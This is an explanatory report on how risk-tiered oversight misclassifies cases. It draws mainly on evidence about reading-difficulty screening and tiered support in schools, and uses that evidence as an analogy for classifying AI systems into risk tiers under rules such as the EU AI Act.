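# Misclassification when AI oversight is set by risk tier: evidence from school screening and from AI rules

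## How oversight tiers are assigned and how an assignment can be wrong

Risk-tiered oversight means regulating an artificial intelligence system more strictly the more dangerous it appears to be. A *tier* is a level of oversight with fixed duties, such as testing, record-keeping or outside review. A *screen* is a quick test that a regulator or company applies to many cases to decide which tier each one enters. The European Union's AI Act works this way, as do the internal policies of several AI developers, which call for stronger safeguards once tests show that a model has a dangerous capability. Schools have long used similar tiers of support for pupils who may need extra teaching, and researchers have measured how often the first test puts a child in the wrong tier.

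*Under-tiering* means placing a case in a lower tier than its true risk or need warrants, and *over-tiering* means placing it in a higher one. Under-tiering is the greater safety concern because the case skips the higher tier's checks, which are the most likely to expose the mistake.

### Why regulators and schools use tiers

The OECD's *Regulating for effectiveness* (2025), a survey of how the organisation's mostly wealthy member countries make and enforce rules, rules out inspecting every product and business because regulators lack the resources and harmless firms would be burdened needlessly. Sorting by risk lets the few available inspectors focus on where a failure would do the most damage.

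Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, read the Act as weighing the harm a system may do against the usefulness of its purpose and the cost of regulating it. On their reading, the Act has three levels. It bans systems with unacceptable risk, sets mandatory requirements for high-risk systems, and leaves minimal-risk systems alone. Because the upper two levels are much more restrictive than the lowest, a company has good reason to want its product classified as minimal-risk.

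In practice, a tier also reflects the budget of the agency that assigns it. Black and Baldwin (2012), in *When risk-based regulation aims low*, worked with the environmental regulators of the United Kingdom and Ireland and concluded that "low risk" in such agencies means low priority. An agency may label only as many sites "high risk" as it has staff to handle. But where riskier firms pay higher fees, an agency short of money has a motive to move more firms into higher tiers.

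For schools, the scarce resource is teaching time. *Screening for Reading Problems in an RTI Framework*, from RTI Action Network, cites a review of early reading programmes that found moderate to large gains when one teacher worked with no more than five children. Most of the programmes used groups of one to three. If a school sends too many pupils to extra lessons, the groups get bigger and the lessons may stop working for the children who needed them.

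### The three school tiers

American schools call this model response to intervention (RTI). A broader version that also covers behaviour and emotional needs is called a multi-tiered system of supports (MTSS). The MTSS Center, which publishes guidance for schools, defines three tiers. Tier 1 is ordinary teaching for everyone. Tier 2 adds small-group sessions, built on a standard programme, for pupils at risk of falling behind. Tier 3 is intensive help fitted to the individual child, for pupils who do not respond to tier 2.

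The What Works Clearinghouse, the US government's service for reviewing education research, recommends that schools screen all pupils in reading at the start of the year and again in the middle. Children who score below the benchmark join small groups that typically meet three to five times a week, for 20 to 40 minutes. Teachers check their progress at least once a month, and those who make minimal progress move on to intensive teaching every day. The model borrows from disease prevention in public health. Its supporters contrast it with an older practice known as "wait to fail", in which, according to *Predicting implementation of response to intervention in math* (2024), a child might not get intensive help until a school referred them for special education.

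*Escalation* means moving a case to a higher tier after its first assignment. *Re-screening* means testing a case again, on a schedule or after some event, to see whether its tier is still right. A teacher checks monthly whether to escalate a pupil in tier 2. Escalation for a pupil in tier 1 depends mostly on re-screening, which schools typically do in fall, winter and spring, according to RTI Action Network's *Universal Screening Within a Response-to-Intervention Model*.

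The *cut-off* is the score or condition at which a case moves from one tier to the next. Schools don't agree on where to set it. Some flag every child below the 25th percentile, which always yields a bottom quarter however well the children read. Others use a fixed benchmark, such as 70 correct words a minute at the start of third grade. The choice of cut-off can greatly change how many children are flagged. RTI Action Network cites a kindergarten test on which 47% of children counted as being at some risk and only 7% as being at high risk.

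Many schools send a flagged child straight to tier 2, while others test the child again first. Each stage of testing is called a *gate*, and a case may have to pass several gates to reach a higher tier. The extra gate saves money because, as *Response-To-Intervention in Finland and the United States* points out, schools would otherwise give costly help to many pupils who did not need it. It cannot identify a child whom the first test missed, because only flagged children are tested again.

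### Counting the errors

To count a screen's errors, an evaluator must compare its results with a *reference standard*. This is a later, more thorough or more expensive assessment that the evaluator treats as correct, such as an end-of-year reading test or a full audit of an AI system.

Suppose a regulator screens 1,000 AI systems, of which 150 are truly high-risk. The *base rate*, the share of all cases that are truly high-risk, is then 15%, the top of the European Commission's 5–15% estimate for high-risk systems. *Sensitivity* is the share of truly high-risk cases the screen places in the high tier, here 80%. *Specificity* is the share of truly low-risk cases the screen places in the low tier, here 90%.

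| | Truly high-risk | Truly low-risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen says high tier | 120 caught (true positives) | 85 over-tiered (false positives) | 205 |
| Screen says low tier | 30 under-tiered (false negatives) | 765 rightly low (true negatives) | 795 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

Of the 795 systems in the low tier, 30 (3.8%) are misclassified, but those 30 are a fifth of all high-risk systems. A regulator who publishes only the smaller figure makes the screen look more successful than it is. Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. The screen sorts 88.5% of systems correctly, but putting every system in the low tier would be 85% accurate and identify no high-risk systems. Similarly, in a smaller example from RTI Action Network, a screen sorts 76% of 85 pupils correctly but misses 10 of the 25 who are at risk.

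The number of misses also depends on how many systems are dangerous. If the base rate rises to 25% and the screen stays the same, with a sensitivity of 80%, the regulator misses 50 systems instead of 30. A test of the screen's quality would show no change. To predict the number of misses, the regulator would have to know the base rate, which is part of what the screening is meant to find out.

Lowering the cut-off reduces misses but increases false alarms. RTI Action Network says schools need sensitivity above 90% and specificity above 80%. The last row of the table below applies exactly 90% and 80% to the original 1,000 systems.

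| Case | Caught | Under-tiered | Over-tiered | Rightly low | Share of low tier in the wrong place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate 15%, sensitivity 80%, specificity 90% | 120 | 30 | 85 | 765 | 3.8% |
| Base rate 25%, same screen | 200 | 50 | 75 | 675 | 6.9% |
| Base rate 15%, sensitivity 90%, specificity 80% | 135 | 15 | 170 | 680 | 2.2% |

With the lower cut-off, the misses fall from 30 to 15, while the high tier grows from 205 systems to 305. Reviewers would have to examine 100 more systems to catch 15 more dangerous ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad a miss is and whether there are enough reviewers.

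### Three sources of under-tiering

A high-risk case can be in the low tier because it was never screened, because the screening result was wrong, or because the case changed after screening. Each problem needs a different remedy. For example, a more accurate test does not help with systems that are never tested.

Sensitivity describes only the cases that someone screens. If 50 of the 150 high-risk systems never came before the regulator, the same screen would catch 80 of the other 100, leaving 70 in the wrong tier. Rules can place unscreened systems in the wrong tier by default. Gasiola and colleagues describe the AI Act's minimal-risk level as a residual category for every system that fits none of the other levels. The danger is greater under *self-classification*, in which the regulated party decides its own tier, because a company that never considers which tier applies may leave no record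 of a decision.

Something similar happens between the gates in schools. In *A Stitch in Time…*, de Bree, van den Boer and colleagues (2022) examined the files of 99 children who were not diagnosed with dyslexia until Grades 4 to 6. For 45 of them, results from Grades 1 and 2 had already justified a referral, but the referral came only after Grade 3. The other 54 had shown no such early signs. The sample includes only children who were eventually diagnosed, so it cannot show how many never were.

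A screen can misclassify a case without anyone intending it. A typical reading screen is short and often measures a single skill, such as reading speed, though reading also takes vocabulary and comprehension. It must also predict a result many months away. AI screens have comparable weaknesses, some of which come from how risk is defined. A common formula multiplies the probability of each possible harm by its severity and adds up the products. Under that formula, a one-in-a-million chance of a harm rated at 100,000 scores 0.1, the same as a one-in-ten chance of a harm rated at 1. Gasiola and colleagues point out that a system with a small chance of an extreme harm can therefore be classified as minimal risk.

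They also warn of "risk hacking", in which a company picks whichever method of measurement gives it the lower tier. One method is to choose a favorable unit of measurement. If each use of a system carries a one-in-a-million chance of harm, the risk per use looks negligible, but the chance of at least one harm over a million independent uses is about 63%. A company can also collect little data. If it estimates probability only from past incidents and has recorded none, it can report a probability of zero. Pupils have no comparable reason to skew their own results, which is one way the comparison with schools may make AI screening look more reliable than it is.

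The last source of error is change after screening. Yinon, Tal and colleagues (2025), in *Kindergarten predictors of dyslexia pathways in Hebrew*, followed 515 children from kindergarten to Grade 4. Of those who had dyslexia at some point, 32% read adequately in Grade 1 but had fallen behind by Grade 4, 33% started badly but recovered, and 35% had difficulty at both ages. A change in the task may partly explain this, because Hebrew-speaking children learn to read with vowel marks and later move to ordinary text, which mostly lacks them. Similarly, an AI system can pass a screen in one setting and then be used in a harder one, or its developer can update it after the screen.

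In *Longitudinal Stability of Reading Difficulties* (2020), 182 of the 1,201 children with no reading difficulty in Grade 2, or about 15%, had one in Grade 6. Of the 231 children who did have a difficulty in Grade 2, 92 no longer had one in Grade 6. Some of this apparent change is probably noise, because the study used the 10th percentile as its cut-off, and measurement error alone can move a child near the cut-off across it.

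It can also be hard to tell a case that changed from one that was misjudged at the start. Yinon and colleagues found that weak awareness in kindergarten of how words are built from smaller meaningful parts predicted the late-emerging cases. A broader early screen might therefore have flagged some children who seemed to change later when judged only by their Grade 1 reading.

In regulation, Black and Baldwin distinguish activities that are low-risk by nature from those that are low-risk only while someone keeps them under control. A site in the second group can become dangerous when its managers leave, even if the activity itself doesn't change. Small risks can also add up. Effluent from one farm does little harm to a river, but effluent from thousands of farms may do a great deal, and an agency that scores each farm separately will place them all in the low tier.

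### Why under-tiering is harder to see

When a system is placed in too high a tier, the mistake tends to come to light without anyone looking for it. The company has a reason to complain because it pays for the extra duties, and the closer review that comes with the high tier gives it a chance to show that the system belongs in a lower one. A company whose system is placed too low has no such reason to speak up, and the people the system might harm may not know that a tier exists.

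The regulator's routine widens the difference because reviewers check only the high-tier systems. In the example above, they review 205 systems and learn that 120 belong in the high tier and 85 do not. They can calculate that 59% of the alarms were justified, but they cannot calculate sensitivity, because the 30 misses are among the 795 low-tier systems they did not review. The direct remedy is a *low-tier audit*, a check of a random sample of low-tier cases to estimate how many are under-tiered. A small audit can mislead, since an inspector who picked 20 of the 795 systems at random would have a 46% chance of finding none of the 30 misses.

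Agency managers struggle to justify even that much checking. Black and Baldwin note that the low tier holds most of the regulated population and that the purpose of sorting by risk is to spend less on that tier. Agencies therefore classify its members only roughly.

Schools can miss late changes for a similar reason. In HealthDay's *Kids' Reading Problems Can Emerge Later* (2003), the psychologist Hollis Scarborough said that late-emerging difficulties are overlooked because schools tend to give the relevant tests only in the earlier grades. But researchers who follow a whole group of children can retest all of them years later, whatever tier each child was in. This gives them a reference standard for both the low and high tiers, so they can count the misses directly. The evidence applies to AI oversight by analogy, and this report later compares the cases to test the analogy's limits.

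## Reading screening in schools: how many children it misses

By 2024, most American states required schools to screen children's reading in kindergarten and at least twice a year through second grade, according to *(Not so) universal literacy screening*, a 2025 survey of educators. California's mandate covers every public school pupil from kindergarten to second grade by 2025–26, according to PACE, a policy research centre in the state. The tests vary widely in accuracy, but in several studies a single test missed between a fifth and two-fifths of the children who later struggled to read.

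### How a school screens young readers

Most kindergartners can't read yet, so the tests measure skills that usually come before reading. The National Center on Improving Literacy's *Curriculum-Based Measurement* (2026) lists the common tasks for kindergarten to second grade. Children name letters, give the sounds that letters make, pick out the first sound of a word, and split a word into its separate sounds. They also read real words and made-up ones, which are useful because no child can have memorised them.

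Reading Rockets' *Early Screening Is at the Heart of Prevention* (2004) estimates that screening takes five to ten minutes per child. It advises schools to start midway through kindergarten, because a low score in the first weeks may only mean that nobody has taught the child letters yet. Predictions improve by the end of first grade, when a teacher can test word reading directly.

Schools and researchers set the cut-off in several ways. Andrade, Andrade and Capellini (2015), in *Collective screening tools for early identification of dyslexia*, describe strict cut-offs of one to two standard deviations below the average, which flag roughly the lowest 16% to 2% of children if scores follow a bell curve. Lenient cut-offs flag the lowest 25% or 30%. In one study they describe, researchers flagged the six lowest scorers in each class. Under that rule, the seventh-weakest reader in a weak class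 gets no help, even if that child reads worse than every flagged child in a stronger class.

The reference standard is usually a longer reading test given a year or more later. In *Predicting Risk for Reading Difficulty among Spanish-English Speaking Students*, Goodrich, Fitton and colleagues (2026) followed 220 children in South Carolina and Texas who heard Spanish at home. In the second half of kindergarten, assistants tested the children's vocabulary, their ability to repeat sentences, how fast they named letters, and whether they could remove a sound from a word. About a year later, the children read real words, made-up words and short passages in both languages. The researchers used each child's results in their better language, so a child who read well in Spanish did not count as struggling because they read poorly in English.

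The researchers still had to decide how low a score meant difficulty. Of the 97 children in English-only classes, 41 scored more than one standard deviation below average, 23 more than one and a half, and 10 more than two. The researchers chose one and a half because the share of children below it was closest to the fifth of pupils to whom schools commonly give extra support. The reference standard therefore also depends on a cut-off, which here partly reflects how many children schools can help.

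### How accurate the tests are

The usual recommendation is sensitivity of at least 90% and specificity of at least 80%, although Goodrich and colleagues note that some researchers accept 80% for both. Common tests mostly fall short of 90% sensitivity. According to RTI Action Network's *Screening for Reading Problems in Grades 1 Through 3*, only a very small number of studies, all predicting first-grade reading, have reached 90% on both measures.

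The table below adds a 2022 study of a tablet-style screening test, *Predicting Word Reading Deficits Using an App-Based Screening Tool at School Entry*. The table's first row comes from research that Goodrich and colleagues cite on Acadience Reading, a common early reading test.

| Screen | Reference standard | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acadience Reading at the end of kindergarten, English learners (Goodrich and colleagues) | Later reading difficulty | 59% | 90% |
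| Spring progress test (RTI Action Network) | State reading test | 79% | 76% |
| App at school entry (*Predicting Word Reading Deficits Using an App-Based Screening Tool at School Entry*) | Word reading at the end of first grade | 81% | 73% |
| English vocabulary in kindergarten, 97 children in English-only classes (Goodrich and colleagues) | First-grade reading | 91% | 55% |
| English letter naming in kindergarten, 123 children in dual-language classes (Goodrich and colleagues) | First-grade reading | 96% | 76% |

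The Acadience test misses 41 of every 100 children who go on to struggle. The spring progress test misses 21, even though children take it shortly before the state test, so a long gap between screening and the state test cannot be the only source of error. The app's sensitivity, the share of struggling children it identifies, has a 95% confidence interval of 68% to 90%. Its developers found the same sensitivity for a version with two tasks and a version with five.

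The results in the last two rows look better than they are because Goodrich and colleagues chose each cut-off after they had the first-grade results, so that sensitivity would be at least 90%. A school that used the same cut-off on new children could expect somewhat worse results. The samples are also small. Only about 22 of the 123 children in dual-language classes had a reading difficulty, so catching or missing one child changes sensitivity by more than four percentage points.

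Their results are more informative about how many other children are wrongly flagged when a test misses so few struggling readers. In the English-only classes, the vocabulary test caught 21 of the 23 struggling readers but also flagged about 33 of the other 74 children. In the dual-language classes, a letter-naming test that took less than five minutes caught about 21 of 22 and flagged 24 of the other 101. The study can't show whether the language of teaching explains the difference, because all the dual-language classes were in Texas and most of the English-only ones were in South Carolina.

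Few tests reach the standard, partly because their scores don't track later reading closely enough. Researchers measure how closely they do with a correlation, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. *Screening Screeners* describes how to calculate a test's error rates from the correlation and the two cut-offs, assuming that both sets of scores follow a bell curve. If a fifth of children go on to struggle, a test needs a correlation of about 0.86 to reach 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity.

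In *Universal Screening in Grades K-2*, January and Klingbeil (2020) pooled studies of brief early reading tests and found correlations between 0.34 and 0.75. Even at 0.75, a test with 80% specificity would catch only about 78% of struggling readers. In *Are Two Screeners Better Than One?*, White and Schatschneider (2024) simulated screening with one test and with two, and also found that meeting the standard requires higher correlations than tests typically achieve. Tests that met it still produced many false alarms. They suggest that setting a fixed minimum for every school may be a mistake.

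Good teaching can also make a screen look less accurate than it is. Suppose ten children would fail a later reading test without extra help, and the screen flags eight of them. If extra lessons bring four of those eight up to standard, only six children fail the test, and the screen had flagged four of them. Its measured sensitivity is then 67% instead of 80%, and the four children who were helped count as false alarms. Suhr (2021), in *An Argument-Based Approach to Early Literacy Curriculum-Based Measure Validation*, uses the medical research term "treatment paradox" for this and notes that its effect on reading screens was unknown.

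### What happens when the cut-off goes up

A low score on a reading test signals risk, so a higher cut-off flags more children. Reading Rockets describes a study that tried two cut-offs on the same 1,000 kindergartners, using only a letter-identification test. The researchers counted a child as a struggling reader if first-grade teachers' ratings later put the child in the bottom 20%.

| Children flagged | Struggling readers caught | Struggling readers missed | False alarms | Sensitivity | Specificity |
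|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 10% (100 children) | 63 | 131 | 37 | 32% | 95% |
| Lowest 25% (250 children) | 118 | 73 | 132 | 62% | 84% |

(The number of struggling readers differs slightly between the two rows, 194 and 191, in the published counts.)

The higher cut-off flagged 150 more children, of whom 55 were struggling readers and 95 were not. It missed 44% fewer struggling readers, but overall accuracy fell from 83.2% to 79.5%. A school that chose its cut-off by overall accuracy would have picked the lower one and missed two-thirds of its struggling readers, though the higher one still missed 38%.

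Reading Rockets argues for flagging too many children, because extra lessons don't harm capable readers and regular progress checks soon show who can leave. Goodrich and colleagues report a similar argument for accepting lower specificity in schools that use tiers of support. Both arguments depend on the school having enough teachers to keep the groups small.

### Testing flagged children a second time

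A school can also keep the lenient cut-off and test the flagged children again before giving them extra lessons. In *Selecting At-Risk First-Grade Readers for Early Intervention*, Compton and colleagues (2010) studied which follow-up tests were worth giving. They tested 355 children in the fall of first grade and checked their reading at the end of second grade. They started with a basic set of tests covering awareness of speech sounds, rapid naming, vocabulary and timed word reading, then added other measures to see which ones improved the predictions.

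Two measures significantly reduced false alarms. In progress monitoring, the children took a short word-reading test repeatedly over several weeks, which showed each child's starting level and rate of improvement. In dynamic assessment, the tester teaches the child something during the test and records how well the child learns it. This helps to distinguish a child who has trouble learning from one who has had little teaching. Two other measures, a test of how fluently children read passages aloud and a teacher's record of the errors a child makes while reading, did not significantly reduce false alarms.

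Giving every child all these tests would take too long, so Compton and colleagues also looked for a quick first stage that would let good readers skip the rest. They tried four two-stage versions. Andrade and colleagues report that the most efficient version first counted how many made-up words a child could read in 45 seconds, then used six weeks of progress monitoring and dynamic assessment. The second stage reduced false alarms and testing time but could not reduce misses.

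Andrade and colleagues also summarise a later study of 783 first-graders in 16 schools. The first stage of screening flagged the six weakest readers in each of 42 classes, or 252 children, of whom 195 stayed in the study. The second stage tested rapid naming, the processing of speech sounds, understanding of spoken language, and nonverbal reasoning. It cut the number who would need tutoring from 195 to 65. By fifth grade, 33 of those 65 had a reading disability and 32 did not. Adding repeated word-reading tests for up to 18 weeks improved specificity by only about one percentage point, so a school could decide whom to tutor in the first two months of the year without losing much accuracy.

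The researchers set the second stage's sensitivity at 91.7%, but that figure covers only children whom the first stage flagged. The other 531 pupils never took the second-stage tests. If the first stage caught 90% of all struggling readers, the two stages together would catch about 83%.

### Failing both tests or failing either one

Each additional test that a child must fail to get help increases the number of struggling readers who are missed. Suppose 100 struggling readers take two tests, each with a sensitivity of 90%, and the tests' errors are independent, so the second test is equally likely to miss a child whether or not the first did. If a child must fail both tests to get help, the first test catches 90 of the 100 and the second catches 90% of those, which leaves 81. A third such test would reduce the number to about 73.

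If failing either test is enough to flag a child, the gates are *in parallel*. The first test misses 10 children and the second catches nine of them, so together they catch 99 of the 100. This rule also produces more false alarms than requiring a child to fail both tests. The table applies each rule to 1,000 pupils, including 200 struggling readers, and assumes that each test has a specificity of 80% and that false alarms are independent too.

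| Rule for getting help | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail one test | 180 | 20 | 160 | 90% | 80% |
| Fail both tests | 162 | 38 | 32 | 81% | 96% |
| Fail either test | 198 | 2 | 288 | 99% | 64% |

Real tests rarely make independent errors. Two tests of letter knowledge will tend to miss the same children, and a shy child may do badly on any test that involves speaking to a stranger. If both tests missed exactly the same 10 children in every 100, screening would catch 90 whether a child had to fail one test or both. Adding a test in parallel therefore helps most when it measures something different from the first. Requiring a child to fail both tests also misses the most additional children in that situation, because each test rules out children whom the other correctly flagged.

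In *Comparison of screening methods for computer adaptive tests*, Forcht and Van Norman (2024) used the records of 13,009 pupils in Grades 3 to 8 to simulate gated screening, combining scores from computer-based reading and maths tests with state test scores. On average, gated screening had a specificity of 97% and a sensitivity of 42%, so it missed more than half of the pupils who later fell short of the state standard. A single reading test used to predict reading did better, with both figures above 70%. The researchers concluded that the results did not justify using several tests.

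The National Center on Improving Literacy's *Direct vs. Multigate* is more favourable to adding a second test. Based on a 2020 study of older elementary pupils by VanMeveren and colleagues, it says a second test improves accuracy and makes schools less likely to overlook a child who needs help. However, a school will overlook fewer of these children only if it also sets its first test to flag more pupils.

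With a lenient first test, two-stage screening can miss fewer struggling readers and raise fewer false alarms than a single test. Suppose the first test has a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of only 60%, and the follow-up has 95% and 80%. If their errors are independent, the two stages catch 184 struggling readers among the same 1,000 pupils, miss 16 and raise 64 false alarms. The single test in the table misses 20 and raises 160. But the school has to give the follow-up to 514 of the 1,000 pupils. If it can't test that many and makes the first cut-off stricter, it will miss more struggling readers.

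In *The Submerged Dyslexia Iceberg*, Italian researchers used two gates in parallel for the first step of a dyslexia survey, sending a child on to further testing if either a teacher's questionnaire or a dictation exercise suggested a problem. This rule picked up 12 of the 13 children who already had a diagnosis, and the thirteenth had just finished treatment. The result is weak evidence of high sensitivity, because teachers may have known about the diagnoses when they filled in the questionnaires, and undiagnosed children are probably harder to find.

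### Difficulties that emerge in later grades

Early screening is limited because some children fall behind only in later grades. In *Longitudinal Stability of Reading Difficulties*, 321 children had a reading difficulty in Grade 6, and for 182 of them (57%) it appeared after Grade 2. A test that identified every child in difficulty in Grade 2 would have found only the other 139. Even allowing for measurement error, a better cut-off in Grade 2 would not find children who did not yet have a difficulty.

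Most accuracy studies end too early to count children whose reading difficulties appear later. Goodrich and colleagues checked reading at the end of first grade, so a child who was screened as low-risk and began to struggle in fourth grade would count as correctly classified. The sensitivity figures in the earlier table cover only difficulties that had appeared by the later test. A kindergarten screen probably catches a smaller share of all eventual difficulties than those figures suggest.

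Sparks (2015), in *Middle School Readers Need More Precise RTI Screenings, Study Finds*, quotes researchers who explain that as children get older, harder texts can expose comprehension problems in pupils who sound out words well and read fluently. The main causes are a limited vocabulary and trouble understanding spoken language, which matter less when books are simple.

Screening pupils again is the obvious way to find those missed the first time. The National Center on Improving Literacy (2026) recommends in its dyslexia guidance that schools screen all pupils in every grade several times a year, but many state mandates require screening only up to second grade.

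### Weakness in a skill the test does not measure

A test can also miss a difficulty that a child already has if it doesn't measure the skill involved. Suppose a pupil sounds out words as well as the average classmate but understands little of what they mean. This pupil scores near the 50th percentile on a test of word reading. Raising the cut-off enough to flag the pupil would flag about half of all pupils, so the school would need a separate test of comprehension to find the difficulty.

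*From Visual Attention to Literacy*, a 2026 study of a visual search test for young children, predicted that the test would have low sensitivity because many reading difficulties come from trouble with the sounds of speech, and a child with that problem may still search a page of symbols well. The study treated the test as a way to find only one group of children at risk.

Relying on a single measure can mislead a school at later stages too. Sparks reports that Jeremy Miciak, Karla Stuebing and colleagues studied pupils in Grades 6 to 8 who had received a year of daily extra reading lessons. Only about a third had responded well when judged on several aspects of reading. Many more would have looked successful on any single measure, and a school that relied on one might have withdrawn help from pupils who still needed it.

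Many early screens leave out spoken language, and the evidence on adding a language test is mixed. RTI Action Network cites a study in which adding a vocabulary test to a test of oral reading fluency significantly improved predictions of third-grade results. Goodrich and colleagues found that English vocabulary was the best single predictor in English-only classes, but combining it with their other tests did not improve predictions. In dual-language classes, all the English tests together had a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 80%, which meets the usual standard, but they judged the gain over letter naming alone too small to justify the extra time.

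Some schools test comprehension alongside fluency. For *An Intervention in Reading Disabilities Using a Digital Tool*, teachers in northern Portugal tested 528 second-graders and flagged those who scored low on reading fluency, listening comprehension or both. All 81 children in the programme that followed had low fluency, and 21 of them also had low listening comprehension. The comprehension test showed which of these children needed broader help, but the fluency test alone would have flagged all 81.

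Schools also have less evidence to guide them on language screening. According to *Promoting Reading Achievement in Children With Developmental Language Disorders*, some published language tests have high reported sensitivity and specificity, but their developers worked with children already known to have a language problem or to be developing typically. An ordinary class includes many borderline children, who are harder to classify, so the same tests may miss more children there.

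## Moving pupils to more intensive teaching: a trial of timing and a national evaluation

After a test flags a struggling reader, the school must decide how soon to give the child more intensive teaching. Two American research teams measured the effects of that move, and their results for first-graders appear to conflict. In a randomised trial, children who went straight to the tier indicated by their first test read better at the end of the year than children who had to move up one tier at a time. In a much larger national evaluation, children who narrowly qualified for extra help ended the year slightly behind those who narrowly missed it.

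### The "wait to fail" objection

The phrase "wait to fail" began as a criticism of special education rules. *Evaluation of Response to Intervention Practices for Elementary School Reading* (Balu, Zhu and colleagues, 2015) explains that schools used to identify a learning disability by a large gap between a child's IQ and achievement. Critics objected that a child had to fall far behind before the gap was wide enough to count. In 2004 Congress barred states from requiring schools to use the gap as a test. It let districts look instead at how well a child responded to proven teaching methods, and let them spend up to 15% of certain federal special education funds on pupils who had no diagnosis but needed support.

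Tiers can bring back the delay they were meant to end if every child starts in ordinary teaching and moves up one tier at a time. A child with severe difficulties must then do badly in tiers 1 and 2 before reaching tier 3. Vaughn, Denton and Fletcher made this objection in 2010 and suggested that schools consider placing the lowest scorers in the most intensive lessons from the start. They argued that first scores increasingly predict who will respond poorly, and that such children find it very hard to catch up later.

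National figures can't show how common this delay is. *Impact of States' Adoption of Response to Interventions (RTI) on Disability Identifications* (Shea, 2026) compared states that adopted tiered support at different times. Adoption reduced the share of pupils identified with a specific learning disability by about 0.23 percentage points, from roughly 6%, and the effect was no longer statistically significant after six years. The drop could mean that early help prevented some difficulties, or that children spent longer in the lower tiers before anyone referred them.

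### A trial of immediate placement

In *To Wait in Tier 1 or Intervene Immediately* (2014), Al Otaiba, Connor and colleagues tested the objection directly with 522 first-graders in 34 classrooms in a south-eastern US city. In September, each child took four tests of letter sounds and word reading, lasting less than five minutes in total, and the teacher rated the child's reading.

A child qualified for tier 3 if the teacher reported severe difficulties and the child scored below the school's 40th percentile on all four tests. A child qualified for tier 2 if the teacher reported severe difficulties or the child had low scores on three of the four tests. Because the percentiles were local, a child in a strong school could rank low and still read normally for their age. The researchers therefore excluded children whose scores were average by national norms.

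Within each classroom, the researchers ranked the children who qualified for the same tier, paired neighbours in the ranking, and randomly picked one of each pair to start in that tier immediately. The other children began in ordinary teaching. After eight weeks, they could move to tier 2 if their scores were still low and their progress was slower than average. Those who still struggled after another eight weeks could move to tier 3.

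Both groups had the same lessons from the same trained tutors, in addition to at least 90 minutes a day of classroom reading and language teaching. In tier 2, groups of four to seven children met for 30 minutes twice a week. In tier 3, groups of one to three met for 45 minutes four times a week and used a more tightly scripted programme. The two groups were designed to differ only in starting date, but children who started earlier also had more lessons because the year ended at the same time for everyone. The table shows how many hours of these lessons a child would receive over the three eight-week periods. It assumes that the child misses no lessons, that a tier 2 child stays in tier 2, and that a tier 3 child in the waiting group moves up as soon as the rules allow.

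| Tier indicated in September | Children placed at once | Children who waited | Hours of extra lessons if placed at once | Hours if moved up one tier at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 180 | 178 | 0 | 0 |
| Tier 2 | 58 | 54 | 24 | 16 |
| Tier 3 | 23 | 29 | 72 | 32 |

The trial therefore measures the full effect of starting in too low a tier, including that of the lessons a child never gets. It can't show whether the same 72 hours would have worked as well if they had begun in December.

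### How much immediate placement helped

At the end of the year, the researchers combined the reading tests and the teacher's rating into one score. The immediate group scored higher, with a reported effect size (*d*) of 0.36. This is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely pupils' scores vary. An effect of this size would move a child from the middle of the waiting group to about its 64th percentile.

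The true advantage may be smaller. The results section gives an effect of 0.31, but in the statistical model behind it the groups differ by 0.17 on a score whose standard deviation is about 1. That difference would lift the same child only to about the 57th percentile. All three figures are averages over the whole sample, including the 358 children who did not qualify for extra lessons in September.

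Those 358 did about equally well in both groups, as expected, because most of them received only the same classroom teaching. By the model's estimates, immediate placement gave an advantage on a standard reading test of about five points to children who qualified for tier 2 and nine points to those who qualified for tier 3. Children gained about 4.7 points a month on this test, so the advantage equalled roughly one month of progress in tier 2 and two months in tier 3. These separate figures are approximate because the model assumes that the benefit changes by an equal amount from each tier to the next. Even with the early start, tier 3 children did not catch up with their tier 1 classmates.

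Immediate placement can also waste lessons on children who would have caught up anyway. Al Otaiba and colleagues thought this was rare, since all 58 children who started in tier 2 still qualified for tier 2 or tier 3 eight weeks later. But a child could move down only after two successful periods, so some may have still qualified only because of this rule. By the third period, 25 of the 58 had done well enough to return to ordinary teaching. Presumably some had benefited from the lessons and others had never needed them, but nobody can tell how many were in each group.

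The waiting group gives a rough idea of how many places a delay would save. In September, 83 of its children qualified for tier 2 or 3, and eight weeks later 68 qualified for tier 2. The delay saved at most 15 places, and part of that drop came from the stricter rule at the second screening, which also required slow progress.

The second screening was useful in the immediate group too. Of the 180 children who started in tier 1, 19 qualified for tier 2 after eight weeks, and three qualified for tier 3 by the third period. Some may have been misjudged in September, and others may have fallen behind later. A school that screened only once would have left all of them in ordinary teaching.

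Two features of the trial may have made the results look better than an ordinary school could expect. The testers knew which group each child was in, and this may have influenced the scores. The researchers also trained the tutors, watched recordings of their lessons and coached them through the year.

### Whether the advantage lasted

*Long-Term Effects of First-Grade Multitier Intervention* (Al Otaiba, Kim and colleagues, 2014) compared the two approaches again in later grades. The study started with 419 first-graders, of whom 352 remained in second grade and 278 in third. At the end of third grade, pupils from the immediate group had higher reading comprehension scores.

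The researchers also divided the at-risk children by how they had responded in first grade. By the end of third grade, those who had been relatively easy to help were reading as well as children who had never been at risk, while those who had needed sustained help were still behind. Among the easily helped children, immediate placement also led to better reading at the end of second grade.

A benefit two years later is surprising from a difference of eight to sixteen weeks, and the loss of a third of the pupils makes it less certain. Random assignment made the two groups similar in first grade, but they could have become different if, for example, more of the weakest readers in one group moved away than in the other.

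Other research makes a lasting effect plausible. *Targeted school‐based interventions for improving reading and mathematics*, a systematic review, reports that the benefits of small-group teaching shrink over time but that researchers still find positive effects up to two years after the lessons end. Only five of the studies it covers measured effects after more than two years.

### The case for waiting

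Schools that wait do so for two reasons. Good classroom teaching is enough for some children who score low in September, so waiting frees places for others. A few weeks of observation also give the school better information, which is the reasoning behind two-stage screening.

Al Otaiba and colleagues cite a 2012 study in which six weeks of progress checks during ordinary teaching best predicted which first-graders would later need special education. The children's response to tier 2 lessons added nothing to the prediction. This supports a short wait in tier 1, but it weakens the argument for keeping a child in tier 2 for months to see whether the lessons help.

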